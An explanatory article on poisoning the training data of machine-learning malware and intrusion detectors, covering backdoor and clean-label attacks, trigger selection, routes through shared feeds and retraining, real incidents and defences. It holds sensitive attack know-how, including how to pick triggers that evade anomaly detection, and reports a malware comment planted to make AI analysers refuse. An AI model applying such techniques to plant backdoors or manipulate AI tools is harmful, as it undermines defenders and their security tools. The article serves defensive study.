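# Poisoning the training data of malware and intrusion detectors

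## What is a poisoned threat detector?

A threat detector is software that looks for signs of an attack. Malware detectors examine files, while intrusion detectors examine network traffic or system logs for signs that someone is breaking into a network or already has. Many detectors of both kinds now use machine learning. A model learns from many past examples how malicious files or activity differ from harmless ones, instead of following rules that an analyst wrote. A poisoned detector is one whose training examples someone has influenced so that the trained model makes the errors this person wants.

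*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a system that generated signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Backdoors, in which the model learns to react to a pattern that only the attacker knows, originated in image recognition in 2017. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) presents its method as the first general one for planting a backdoor in a malware detector that works on tables of numbers.

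The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of such attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), to give the field a common vocabulary. The latest edition listed on NIST's web page for the report, by Vassilev and colleagues, is from March 2025. A note from June 2025 warns of an error on the page that indexes the attack types.

### One record, from log line to verdict

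In a hypothetical example, a company monitors its office network with Zeek, a tool that writes one log line for every connection. Within half a minute, one computer on the network makes three connections to port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic.

| Start | Protocol | Duration (s) | Bytes sent | Bytes received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:05 | TCP | 1.8 | 900 | 5,200 |
| 09:14:11 | TCP | 0.4 | 300 | 1,100 |
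| 09:14:20 | TCP | 6.0 | 2,400 | 700 |

A typical classifier needs the same number of inputs for every case, but the number of log lines varies. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) therefore groups the lines by 30-second window, internal address and destination port, and computes counts, sums, minima and maxima for each group. For the invented computer, this gives 3 TCP connections, 3,600 bytes sent (smallest 300, largest 2,400), 7,000 bytes received (smallest 700, largest 5,200) and 8.2 seconds of connection time. Each number is a feature, and the list of them in a fixed order, (3, 3600, 300, 2400, 7000, 700, 5200, 8.2), is the feature vector.

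An analyst who knows the computer is clean labels the vector 0, for benign; a 1 would mean malicious. The vector and its label are added to many thousands of others in the training set, and a training algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as the algorithm can get them. Once the company deploys the model, every new window goes through the same calculation and is classified as 0 or 1.

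The model soon becomes less accurate because malware changes, so the company has to collect new records and train again. A window that the old model classified last week may be a training example for the next one. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) identifies this retraining as the opportunity for poisoning, particularly where the new samples come from outside feeds.

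Tampering is conceivable at every stage. The right-hand column gives the capability it would take, in NIST's terms.

| Stage | What an attacker might change | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Activity and log | Adds connections, which alter the features | Training data control |
| Stored vectors | Edits the numbers themselves | Training data control |
| Labelling | Turns a 1 into a 0 | Control of labels (NIST calls its absence the "label limit") |
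| Training | Alters the code or the finished model | Source code control, model control |
| Verdict | Alters the malicious activity before the detector sees it | Testing data control |
| Retraining | Any of the training-stage changes, at each new round | As above |

How hard each of these is in practice depends on who can reach that stage. Most research on poisoning detectors studies data-only attacks, in which the attacker influences records but does not alter the company's code or servers.

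### Feature space and problem space

Researchers call the table of numbers the feature space, and the real connections or files behind it the problem space. An attack that is easy in feature space can be impossible in problem space. Anyone editing the table can change the largest transfer in the invented window from 2,400 bytes to 100. On a live network, the attacker whom Severi and colleagues assume in their network study can add traffic but cannot remove or modify existing traffic, so the attacker cannot lower a maximum. Adding a connection to change one feature also changes others. A fourth connection that sends 500 bytes raises the total sent to 4,100, but it also raises the connection count to 4 and lengthens the total duration.

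Files pose a different problem, which is that most of the features describing them are hard to control. In their malware study, Severi and colleagues used EMBER, a public dataset that describes each Windows program by 2,351 numbers, or features. Most of these come from hashing, a calculation that maps things like the text strings in a file to a fixed set of buckets, and they are very hard to manipulate. That left 35 features that one could edit directly. Some of these depend on each other (adding a writable section also increases the total number of sections), so the researchers could set only 17 on arbitrary Windows programs.

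This matters when interpreting any success rate. Utomo and colleagues respected the restriction and built their patterns from 17 such features on the 2018 edition of EMBER, but they changed only feature vectors, not working programs. Their results show how the model reacts to a pattern. They did not test whether real malware could carry that pattern and still run.

### Detectors that learn only normal behaviour

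The detector described so far is a supervised classifier, which needs labeled examples of both classes. An unsupervised detector trains on unlabeled records, and its operator assumes that nearly all of them are harmless. The model learns what ordinary records look like and raises an alarm at any record that differs too much from them. If windows on port 443 usually send between 1,000 and 6,000 bytes, the detector flags one that sends 90,000, whatever the cause.

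A detector that learns only from normal activity has no labels to falsify, so an attacker would instead try to change what it treats as normal. Vassilev and colleagues cite detectors for industrial control systems, which operators often retrain on data from the running plant because sensor readings drift over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while that data is being collected can teach the detector to accept them, so that the real attack raises no alarm.

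### What the attacker is after

Poisoning changes the model during training, whereas in evasion the attacker changes the malware, or the way it communicates, until an untampered model misses it. Severi and colleagues point out in the malware study that a backdoor takes more effort at the outset but can then hide many different malware samples, while an evasion attacker has to find a workable change for each one.

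The crudest form of poisoning, which NIST calls an availability attack, aims to make the whole detector unreliable. In the 2008 spam case, the researchers produced junk mail full of words from legitimate messages, and the filter trained on it began to block legitimate mail. An operator has a decent chance of noticing such an attack because accuracy and similar measures fall sharply.

In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the detector to misclassify only one or a few chosen samples. These samples need no special mark at detection time, because the poisoned model has learned the wrong answer for them and for very similar ones.

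A backdoor attack targets every sample that contains the attacker's trigger. NIST's glossary lists "trojan" as another word for the trigger pattern. The attacker has to put the trigger into both the training data and the malware, and Vassilev and colleagues note that no other attack in the literature requires control over both training and test data. They class targeted and backdoor poisoning as integrity attacks, because the system keeps working but produces the outputs the attacker chose. The distinction between integrity and availability attacks is not always clear. The taxonomy lists the control-system case under availability, although a detector that raises no alarm during a real attack looks more like an integrity failure.

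### Why the labels usually stay correct

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is label flipping, in which the attacker adds a trigger to malicious records and marks them benign. In an intrusion detection example, *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) set one feature of malicious traffic to a fixed value and relabelled that traffic as benign. The resulting neural network was 99.38% accurate on clean data and 99.86% accurate on the poisoned data, where the attacker's chosen label counted as correct. NIST defines label flipping more strictly, to cover only attackers who change nothing but the labels.

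Attackers mostly cannot plant false labels on malware files, because they would have to fool dozens of antivirus engines at once. Security companies buy or download samples from platforms where anyone can submit a file, and the platform labels each file by running many antivirus engines on it. EMBER counted a file as malicious only if at least 40 engines on VirusTotal, the best-known of these platforms, had flagged it.

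In a clean-label attack, every altered record keeps its correct label. The attacker adds the trigger to a harmless program and submits it. Antivirus engines correctly label the program benign, so an auditor who rechecked every label in the training set would find no mistake. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples than those that flip labels.

Antivirus votes are a strong obstacle, though perhaps less strong than the early work assumed. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* that outsiders can manipulate such labels. In a controlled test with 13 engines, they got harmless programs labelled malicious and malware labelled benign. On VirusTotal itself, they could still get harmless programs labelled malicious. Their altered malware lost many of its detections there but did not consistently pass as benign, as someone hiding malware would need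 it to.

### The backdoor as a formula

Write $F$ for the model that training would have produced from untouched data, and $F_b$ for the one that came out of the poisoned data. Both return 0 for benign and 1 for malicious. A trigger is a set of feature-value pairs, $T = \{(f_1, v_1), \dots, (f_k, v_k)\}$, and $x_T$ is the vector $x$ after the attacker has overwritten those $k$ features with those values. The attacker would ideally like

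$$F_b(x) = F(x) \quad \text{for every ordinary } x,$$

$$F(x_T) = 1 \ \text{ and } \ F_b(x_T) = 0 \quad \text{for every malicious } x.$$

In the invented network, $T$ might be "5 TCP connections, and 4,000 bytes in the largest reply". The attacker arranges for some harmless windows to have both properties, and they enter the training set with their true label, 0. If there are enough of these windows, and few records with the opposite label have the same combination, the retrained model associates it with label 0 and classifies an infected computer that produces it as harmless.

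The first line of the formula keeps the attack hidden. The condition $F(x_T) = 1$ separates a backdoor from evasion, because if the clean model already classified malware with the pattern as benign, the attacker would have no reason to poison the training data.

### Measuring a backdoor, and why accuracy misses it

Suppose a company tests two malware detectors, one clean and one poisoned, on 10,000 ordinary files, half of them malicious. A researcher who knows the poisoned detector's trigger then tests both on another 1,000 malicious files that contain it. All figures are invented.

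| | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary malicious files caught (of 5,000) | 4,900 | 4,895 |
| Ordinary benign files flagged (of 5,000) | 50 | 52 |
| Malicious files with trigger caught (of 1,000) | 980 | 196 |

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary files that a model judges correctly. It is (4,900 + 4,950) / 10,000, or 98.50%, for the clean model and 98.43% for the poisoned one. The false positive rate, the share of benign files that a model flags, rises from 1.00% to 1.04%. Vendors watch this rate because false alarms cost them money. The attack success rate is the share of triggered malware that the poisoned model misses, counting only files that the clean model catches. Here it is (980 − 196) / 980, or 80%. The other 20 triggered files are excluded because the clean model also missed them. Some papers, including the malware study by Severi and colleagues, instead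 report the poisoned model's accuracy on triggered malware, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

The company sees only the first two rows, and nothing in them looks wrong, because its test files almost never contain the trigger. If 5 of the 5,000 ordinary malicious files happened to contain it, even a backdoor that never fails could make only five verdicts wrong, which is 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. Chance alone can change accuracy by more than that. When Utomo and colleagues ran each of their experiments three times, the standard deviation of clean accuracy reached 0.26 points in one experiment.

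They poisoned 1% of the training data from the 2018 edition of EMBER in sixteen different ways. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.59% and 97.99%, while the average attack success rate ranged from 5.81% to 98.87%. The model from the most successful attack had slightly higher clean accuracy (97.92%) than the model from the least successful one (97.66%), so a buyer who compared the two on accuracy would have picked the more vulnerable one.

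Errors are even easier to miss in network data, because malicious windows are rare. One of the unpoisoned models in the network study by Severi and colleagues was 99.9% accurate but still missed 7.5% of the malicious data points. They tracked the F1 score instead, which combines the share of alarms that are justified with the share of malicious points caught. They reported that poisoning changed this score by less than 0.037 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A careful operator might notice even a drop that small. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026), Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues planted backdoors by altering as little as 0.001% of the training data and saw no loss on the standard measures.

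A defender could search for the trigger by changing one feature at a time and checking whether the model then classifies attack traffic as benign. Spelter and colleagues tried this and found that clean models, too, are often very sensitive to changes in a single feature. They ranked the features of one poisoned model by how small a change was enough to flip its classification of most attack traffic, and the backdoor feature came only 21st. They therefore compared each suspect model with a second one trained on data they had reason to trust.

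## How could altered records reach the training data, and what blocks each route?

Spelter and colleagues' comparison needs records that no attacker has influenced, and whether a company has them depends on where its records came from. In their 2008 attack on spam filters, Nelson and colleagues assumed that the adversary can control some of the training data, which they called the contamination assumption. An attacker can gain this control over the training data of malware and intrusion detectors in five main ways, some of which require much more access than others.

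| Route | Access the attacker needs | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Edits to stored logs or feature tables | Permission to write to the company's storage | Hashes, signatures, append-only storage |
| Downloaded public datasets | Control of a site that hosts the data, or of the download | Publisher's hashes, checked on arrival |
| Files submitted to shared feeds | An account on the platform | Proof of origin, caps per contributor |
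| Ordinary-looking network activity | A computer inside, or a server that inside computers contact | Caps per source |
| Automatic retraining on production data | The ability to send things to the detector, or to report its mistakes | Delay, comparison with the old model, reference data |

### Edits to stored records

An intruder with write access to the database could edit the invented feature vector from the office network, (3, 3600, 300, 2400, 7000, 700, 5200, 8.2). They could change the connection count from 3 to 5, the largest reply from 5,200 bytes to 4,000, and the label. The limits of problem space do not apply, because no computer has to produce traffic that matches the new values.

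This route also requires a break-in or an insider, but that is less of an obstacle than it should be. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US research organisation MITRE, describes a 2020 case in which the face recognition company Clearview AI had misconfigured its code repository so that anyone could register an account. Outside researchers found credentials there for cloud storage that held 70,000 video samples. MITRE reports no tampering, but warns that someone with access to training data could cause any misclassification they wanted.

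The usual defence is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing even one digit in the file changes the code, so a company can compute the code when a record arrives and check that it still matches before training. An intruder who can replace both the records and the stored codes can evade this check. A digital signature blocks that attack, because only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid one. Append-only storage allows new entries but prevents changes to old ones.

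In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom included these measures in joint guidance, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025). CISA's announcement, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), encourages defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance. Under the recommended scheme, a company signs the original data, and anyone who revises it signs the revision. Each lasting change becomes a new entry with a note of what changed. The company verifies the database's certificate before a training run. If the check fails, it stops the training and audits the whole database for modifications.

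These checks protect a record only after it is first hashed. If someone alters a log before then, on the machine that writes it, there will be no mismatch. An employee with a valid key can also sign a false revision, although the signature shows whose key was used.

### Downloaded datasets

Some public datasets are lists of links, and the content behind a link can change after the publisher has checked it. NSA and its partners describe split-view poisoning, in which an attacker buys expired domains that a dataset still links to and replaces their content. They say that buying enough domains to poison a dataset effectively costs roughly $1,000 in many cases, and $60 for one image collection. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia shortly before a scheduled snapshot, so the snapshot preserves the edit even if a volunteer reverts it an hour later. The agencies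 cite an analysis that found attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

They recommend that publishers counter the first attack by attaching a hash to every item, and that downloaders discard any item that doesn't match its hash. To counter the second, the site can randomise the order of its snapshots or freeze edits long enough for reviewers to see them.

Both examples come from text and image collections. EMBER is less exposed because it consists of the feature vectors themselves, so checking a single hash of the download would reveal a substitution. But a matching hash shows only that the downloader has what the publisher released, and the hash would still match if the publisher had collected poisoned files.

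### Activity that the log records truthfully

Suppose the attacker runs an ordinary-looking website, and several clean office computers visit it. The page takes five connections to load, and the largest reply is 4,000 bytes, which matches the invented trigger from the formula above. Zeek logs the connections correctly, the company hashes and signs the log, and an analyst correctly labels the window benign. Every integrity check passes because nobody has falsified anything.

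The main limit of log integrity as a defence against poisoning is that hashes, signatures and append-only storage reveal edits to a record but do not show why the recorded event took place. The agencies acknowledge a similar limit in content credentials, which are signed metadata about where a file came from. These credentials do not by themselves establish whether the content is true.

An attacker who submits a real, working program to a feed is in the same position as the attacker with the website. The defender's remaining options are to check where a record came from and to limit how much any one source can influence the model.

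### Limiting what one source can contribute

The simplest rule would be to train only on data from trusted sources, which NSA and its partners advise as far as possible, but these sources can't supply enough data for malware detectors. According to Severi and colleagues, a good classifier needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, and the hard part is covering the variety of harmless software, including companies' in-house programs, old versions of popular programs, and the same code built with different compilers. Vendors' own vetted collections are small, so the rest comes from shared feeds. *Exploring Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2019), a conference talk, named two of these platforms, VirusTotal and ReversingLabs, as an ideal route for getting altered files into the training data.

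So vendors need a careful way to use untrusted files. MITRE also recommends provenance records, which list the source of each dataset and every modification to it. These records will rarely identify a poisoned file in advance, but they help an analyst who has found one bad file remove everything else from the same submitter and retrain the detector.

A stricter version requires evidence that a file exists outside the feed. Batchelder and Jia (2013) told other vendors in *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* that, after crafted files fooled Microsoft's automated detection in 2013, the company added a statement of each sample's origin to its requirements for sharing samples. That would have been a good test for the crafted files, which nobody had ever seen in the wild. The 2025 guidance contains a related idea for web data, which is to trust an item only if it appears on many independent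 sites. Applied to programs, such a rule would also exclude many of the rare in-house ones that vendors are short of.

Vendors can also cap how much each contributor adds to the training data. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, an overview that draws on his work at Google, suggests limiting how many examples each user can contribute, or giving a user's examples less weight the more of them there are. How much this helps depends on how many records the attacker needs. To supply 1% of a training set the size of EMBER's, an attacker would need 6,000 files, which would take 100 accounts if the vendor accepted at most 60 files from each. With 50 million files, 1% is 500,000, and opening enough accounts becomes a real burden. But at the 0.001% that sufficed for Spelter and colleagues on network data, the attacker would need only 500 records.

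On a monitored network, the contributor is a computer or an outside address. Capping each computer's contribution limits an attacker who has taken over one machine. It is much less effective against the website in the example, because each visitor contributes only a few windows.

### Retraining on production data

Some detectors retrain on the data they process in use. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, describes a spam model that trains on the headers of real messages, using an older anti-spam engine's verdicts as labels. This takes little effort and keeps the model current. But any spam that slips past the older engine enters the training set labeled "not spam", so an attacker can add mislabeled samples without direct access to the training data.

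Bursztein recommends two checks before a retrained model goes live. Engineers can run it beside its predecessor on the same traffic and count the verdicts that change. They can also keep a golden dataset, a curated set of known attacks and known normal content, and refuse to launch any model that gets it wrong. Both checks should catch clumsy poisoning, but a backdoor would probably pass them, as it passes an accuracy test, because the data doesn't contain the trigger.

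A company can also hold new records back for a few weeks before training on them. This gives antivirus engines time to correct their early verdicts, and an attacker who relies on wrong labels has to keep up the deception for longer. NSA and its partners favour measures that lengthen the time an attacker must control the data, though they make the point about web snapshots. Waiting does little against a clean-label attack, since its labels are already correct. It also leaves the defender with an old model that becomes more outdated in the meantime.

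The agencies also offer a rule of thumb for telling poisoning from drift, the natural change in data over time. Gradual changes in a model's performance are more likely to be drift, and abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. This works for attacks meant to wreck the detector, but it works badly for backdoors, which hardly change ordinary performance. If a patient attacker shifted what a detector classifies as normal in small steps, the change would also look just like drift.

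For poisoned data that still gets through, the guidance recommends anomaly detection and sanitisation before every training run. It also suggests that buyers consider requiring suppliers to formally certify that their data contains no known compromised material. The agencies describe filtering at web scale as a best-effort endeavour and say that prescribing exact methods is impractical for now.

### What the attacker has to know

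An attacker who can get records into the training set still has to choose what to put in them. This requires knowing which features the detector measures, because a pattern it never measures cannot become a trigger. It also helps to know which features affect the model's output most. The attacker can learn this by querying the model or by training a surrogate (a stand-in model) on similar data.

Severi and colleagues measured how well the attack works when the attacker lacks some of this knowledge. They used two kinds of detector, a neural network and LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. An attacker with the right type of model but only 20% of the training data did almost as well as one with all of it, with a difference of about 4 percentage points. Not knowing the type of model didn't hinder the attacker much either. When the researchers used a neural network to choose a 16-feature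 trigger and poisoned 1% of LightGBM's training data with it, LightGBM's accuracy on malware with the trigger fell by about 82%.

The attack became much weaker once the researchers combined such gaps with the restriction to the 17 features that one can set on real Windows programs:

| What the attacker works with | Victim | Triggered malware missed |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the victim model, 1% poisoning | LightGBM | 55% |
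| A surrogate of the other type | LightGBM | 45% |
| A surrogate of the other type | Neural network | 43% |
| A surrogate, 20% of the data and a stealthier trigger, 1% poisoning | LightGBM | about 11% |
| The same, 4% poisoning | LightGBM | about 40% |

The attacker in the last two rows, probably the closest to a real outsider, had to supply 4% of the training set to hide two in five files. As in all the other tests, this attacker knew the exact list of features, so the results don't show how much a wrong guess about them would weaken the attack.

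Keeping that list secret may be difficult. MITRE describes a 2021 exercise in which Kaspersky's researchers attacked one of the company's own malware models. In cloud-based products of this type, software on the customer's computer calculates the features and sends them to the vendor, which gives the customer access to part of the system. Knowing the features was enough for the researchers to get most of their modified malware past the model. In 2019, outside researchers built a working copy of a commercial email filter from the scores it left in message headers. Both were evasion attacks, but a poisoner would want the same information.

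Bursztein advises revealing as little as possible by withholding confidence scores and detailed error codes, delaying answers, and limiting how often anyone can test the system. He adds that such limits have helped create an active black market in fake accounts and hijacked computers, which would also help an attacker get around caps on contributions.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

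Microsoft reported the clearest case, an attack on its own antivirus systems. On 7 March 2013 its antivirus software began to flag three harmless programs as malware, including a printer installer. The error affected hundreds of thousands of customers and took up to eight hours to fix. Jia and Batchelder (2013) explained in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* that someone had fed Microsoft's automated systems hundreds of crafted harmless files the day before the false detections began. The files contained fragments of the patterns that antivirus companies use to recognise malware, so the systems created detections for clean software.

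Batchelder and Jia counted about 2,000 crafted junk files in a second wave that began in late April. Many vendors passed the files to each other, and two ended up in the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that rates antivirus products. Microsoft also checked for false reports in its telemetry, the data its software sends back from customers' computers, and found none.

The poisoning targeted an automated system that writes detection signatures, so it has more in common with the 2006 attack on worm signatures than with a backdoor in a trained classifier. But it shows that outsiders could get crafted files through the shared feeds and change what a major product detected.

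Companies other than Microsoft were also targeted. Kaspersky Lab (2015) stated that an unknown source had uploaded bad files to VirusTotal in 2012, causing false alarms at several companies, including Kaspersky. It was responding to a Reuters report in which anonymous former employees said Kaspersky had faked malware to harm its rivals. Kaspersky's chief executive denied this. The head of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, then told the security news site Krebs on Security (2015) that Dr.Web and Kaspersky had both experimented with ways to expose vendors who blindly accepted other firms' verdicts. It remains unclear who was behind the 2012 files.

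MITRE's entry "VirusTotal Poisoning" describes a separate incident, which it dates to 2020. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual number of reports about one ransomware family. Someone had used an automatic tool to produce many mutated variants of a sample and had uploaded them to VirusTotal within a short time. Most of the variants would not run, yet several vendors began to classify them as that ransomware. The entry is evidence that a stranger's uploads can influence the labels vendors assign. It also claims that the variants poisoned the data used by machine learning models, but it names no model, gives no measurement and cites no references. It does not suggest that any detector missed malware as a result.

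The attacks on Gmail's spam filter are closer to what a malware author would want. Bursztein reports at least four large attempts to skew the filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, in which spammers marked huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". These attempts show that real attackers try to poison a production classifier so that it lets their material through, but he does not report whether any of them worked. The spammers also falsified labels through a feedback button, which has no direct equivalent for malware files whose labels come from dozens of antivirus engines.

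None of these cases is a backdoor in a malware or intrusion detector, but that is weak evidence that no such backdoors exist. Microsoft found its attacker because customers' printers stopped installing, and McAfee because the number of reports jumped. A working backdoor would produce neither sign, so the public record would consist mostly of attacks with visible effects even if backdoors had also been planted.

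A 2026 case that can be confused with poisoning is a form of evasion, because the attackers changed neither the training data nor the model. The security company ESET found a malicious script containing a comment that asks for help making a nuclear weapon. The script was part of the toolset of a Russia-aligned group that targets Ukraine. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* reports ESET's explanation of the technique, which ESET calls GuardBreaker. The comment does nothing when the script runs. It is meant to trigger the safety rules of any AI system that an analyst asks to examine the script, so that the system refuses to continue the analysis. Clean training records would not protect against this. ESET's head of AI, Juraj Janosik, recommends backing up AI analysis with other layers, such as sandboxing, which runs a suspicious file in isolation and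 monitors what it does.

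## Why can a few altered features make a model miss malware?

A classifier must label every possible feature vector, but its training set covers only some of them. Most programs resemble many others, so the model has thousands of examples to go on. Other parts of feature space contain few or no training records, so the model's labels there rest on very little evidence. An attacker can fill one of these sparse regions by adding a few hundred harmless programs that share an unusual combination of feature values and are labelled benign. The model then learns to label that region benign, including any malware that the attacker alters to fall within it.

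Severi and colleagues explain the attack by its effect on the decision boundary, which separates the vectors that the model classifies as malicious from those it classifies as benign. The altered records pull the boundary in one direction, while the unaltered records nearby and all the features that the attacker does not control hold it in place. The attack can still succeed if there are enough altered records, if few other records lie near them, or if the model already had low confidence in that region.

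Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, treat the poisoned training set as a mixture in which a share $\rho$ of the records are altered and labelled benign, and the rest are clean. Write $p(x)$ for the density of clean records around a point $x$, $q(x)$ for the density of altered records there, and $f(x)$ for the fraction of the clean ones that are malicious. From such a mixture, a learner with unlimited data would estimate

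$$P(\text{malicious} \mid x) = \frac{(1-\rho)\,p(x)\,f(x)}{(1-\rho)\,p(x) + \rho\,q(x)}.$$

The estimate stays close to $f(x)$ where clean records are dense, because the term $\rho\,q(x)$ has little effect there. It falls towards zero where there are almost no clean records, because the altered ones make up most of the denominator.

Wang and colleagues show that the most effective trigger of a given size moves records in the direction where the clean data thin out fastest. If the clean data do not vary in some direction, for example because a feature has the same value in every record, an arbitrarily small change in that direction can work as a trigger. Their attacker picks records of both classes and relabels them all as benign, so these results do not directly cover clean-label attacks, but the formula holds for any altered records with a benign label.

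### A worked example

Naive Bayes is a classifier simple enough to work through by hand. For each feature value, it divides the value's frequency in malicious records by its frequency in benign records and takes the natural logarithm of the ratio. A positive result is evidence of malware, and a negative result is evidence of a harmless file. The classifier adds the results for all features to get the log-odds $L$, and the probability that the file is malicious is $1/(1+e^{-L})$.

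In an invented training set of 10,000 benign and 10,000 malicious records, a rare pattern occurs in 5 of each. The ratio of its frequencies in the two classes is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the pattern is not evidence for either class. The model gives a malware sample whose other features add up to +3 a 95% probability of being malicious, with or without the pattern.

An attacker now adds 100 benign records that have the pattern, which is 0.5% of the enlarged training set. The pattern occurs in 105 of 10,100 benign records and still in only 5 of the 10,000 malicious ones, so it contributes

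$$\ln \frac{5/10{,}000}{105/10{,}100} \approx -3.03.$$

This cancels the +3 from everything else in the file. The probability falls to 49%, and a detector that raises an alarm above 50% lets the malware through. For files without the pattern, the verdict hardly changes.

The result is very different if the pattern was common to begin with:

| | Rare pattern | Common pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Clean records with the pattern, in each class | 5 | 2,000 |
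| Benign records with it after poisoning | 105 | 2,100 |
| Contribution to the log-odds | −3.03 | −0.04 |
| Probability that the sample is malicious | 49% | 95% |

The common pattern could not cancel the +3, no matter how many benign records the attacker added. It occurs in a fifth of the malicious records, so even if every benign record contained it, its contribution would fall only to ln 0.2, or about −1.61.

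The addition is correct only if the features are independent within each class. Knowing one feature of a malicious file must not help predict another, and the same must hold for benign files. Real features often violate this (a file with more writable sections also has more sections in total), and naive Bayes then counts the same evidence twice. The assumption also means the pattern subtracts 3.03 from the score of every file that has it, whatever else the file contains.

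The example treats the pattern as a single feature. If the pattern is instead a combination of two values, with each value as a separate feature, naive Bayes cannot learn the effect of the combination itself. Suppose each value occurs in 2,000 records of each class. The 100 altered records then shift the log-odds by about −0.08 in total, even if almost no clean record has both values.

### Decision trees and neural networks

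A decision tree can learn combinations of features. It applies a series of tests to feature values, such as whether a file has more than four sections, and each path through the tests ends in a leaf. The verdict for a leaf depends on the training records that reached it. Two or three tests may be enough to isolate the records with the attacker's pattern. In the rare case above, this leaf would contain 105 benign records and 5 malicious ones, so the tree would give everything in it a 4.5% probability of being malicious. Unless the tree applied further tests, the suspicious features that were worth +3 in naive Bayes would have no effect.

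But the tree may also never test for the trigger pattern, and then altering the 100 records achieves nothing. Training picks the tests that best separate the two classes. If the tree already classifies the altered records as benign using other features, a test for the trigger improves the separation little.

Utomo and colleagues compared altering randomly chosen benign files with altering benign files that resemble malware, which lie closer to the decision boundary. On the 2024 edition of EMBER, switching to the malware-like files raised the success rate of a trigger made of rare values from 16% to 99%. The way LightGBM trains probably helps to explain why the choice of files matters. It builds its trees one after another, and each new tree corrects errors that the earlier ones left. The model has trouble with malware-like benign files, so a feature pattern that marks them as benign helps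 it classify them correctly.

A neural network passes weighted sums of its inputs through several layers. It can also learn combinations of features, but it has no leaves that can isolate a few records, and changing its weights to fit those records also changes its output for other files. Severi and colleagues found their network harder to poison than LightGBM. They could fool LightGBM with 8 of 2,351 features, while for the network, the size of the trigger mattered more than the number of altered records. This may be because one feature usually changes a network's output only slightly, so a trigger needs many features to outweigh the rest of the file.

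### SHAP values and influential features

SHAP values estimate how much each feature contributed to a verdict in models such as a neural network or an ensemble of a hundred trees, where the effect of one feature depends on the others. In naive Bayes, one can read these contributions directly from the model. The method comes from game theory, where the same calculation divides a payoff fairly among players who earned it together.

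Suppose a model's average output is a log-odds of 0. Revealing only that a file lacks a digital signature raises the output to 1, as does revealing only that the file contains a block of random-looking data. Revealing both raises it to 3. The missing signature therefore adds 1 if it is revealed first and 2 if it is revealed second. Its SHAP value is the average over both orders, 1.5, and the random-looking data also gets 1.5. These two values and the baseline of 0 add up to the output of 3. With more features, the calculation averages over more orders, and in practice software approximates it.

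A positive SHAP value means that the feature pushed the prediction towards malicious, and a negative one means that it pushed towards benign. To judge a feature across the whole dataset, Severi and colleagues add up its values over all files in two ways. The plain sum shows which class the feature favours overall. The sum of absolute values shows how much the model relies on the feature, in either direction. For example, a feature that contributes +2 in half the files and −2 in the other half has a plain sum of zero, although the model depends on it heavily.

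Influential features are more useful to the attacker because the model's output already depends on their values. The altered records only have to change how one of those values affects the output. If the trees rarely split on a feature, two files that differ only in that feature get nearly the same output, so the altered records would first have to make the model use the feature.

Severi and colleagues derive two strategies from this. An attacker can choose feature values that give the model only weak evidence either way, so the altered records easily outweigh it. Or the attacker can choose values that the model already associates with the benign class and strengthen that association.

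### Rare values stand out, common values compete

After choosing the features, the attacker has to choose a value for each. Rare values are appealing, as the naive Bayes example shows, because few clean records contain them and can counteract the poisoned ones. But a few hundred records that share a value found almost nowhere else are also easy to notice.

Utomo and colleagues measured this trade-off. They searched the poisoned training data with Isolation Forest, an algorithm that divides the data at random and flags records it can separate from the rest in a few steps. On the 2018 edition of EMBER, with malware-like files as carriers, the rarest values gave the attack a success rate of 98%, but Isolation Forest caught every altered record. It caught none of the records altered with values copied from typical benign files, but the success rate fell to 43%.

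The attacker can also choose intermediate values. With values from near the top of each feature's usual range, the attack succeeded 94% of the time and the algorithm caught only 6% of the altered records. On the 2024 edition, the algorithm caught 29%, and the attack succeeded about as often.

The middle ground exists partly because a combination can be rare even if every value in it is common. If each of four values occurs in one file out of ten, independently of the others, only one file in 10,000 has all four. When Severi and colleagues picked each feature's value separately, three or four features were enough to produce a combination that no clean record shared. A model that learns combinations can easily pick up such a trigger, while a defender who checks one feature at a time may see nothing odd.

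They also built triggers by a more careful method, choosing each new value from those found in real benign files that already had all the earlier ones. Even with up to 32 features, hundreds or thousands of real files matched the whole pattern. They then tested the altered benign files on an unpoisoned neural network. When the values had been chosen separately, the network often recognised almost none of these files as benign, which a vendor might notice if it ran its old model over new submissions. With the more careful method, the network's accuracy on the files changed by only about 0.3 percentage points.

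### Red herrings

Attackers can also poison the malicious samples in the training data. *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) described red herring attacks, in which malware carries a feature it does not need. The learner comes to rely on that feature, and later versions of the malware leave it out to evade detection. The labels are correct here too, because the samples are malicious.

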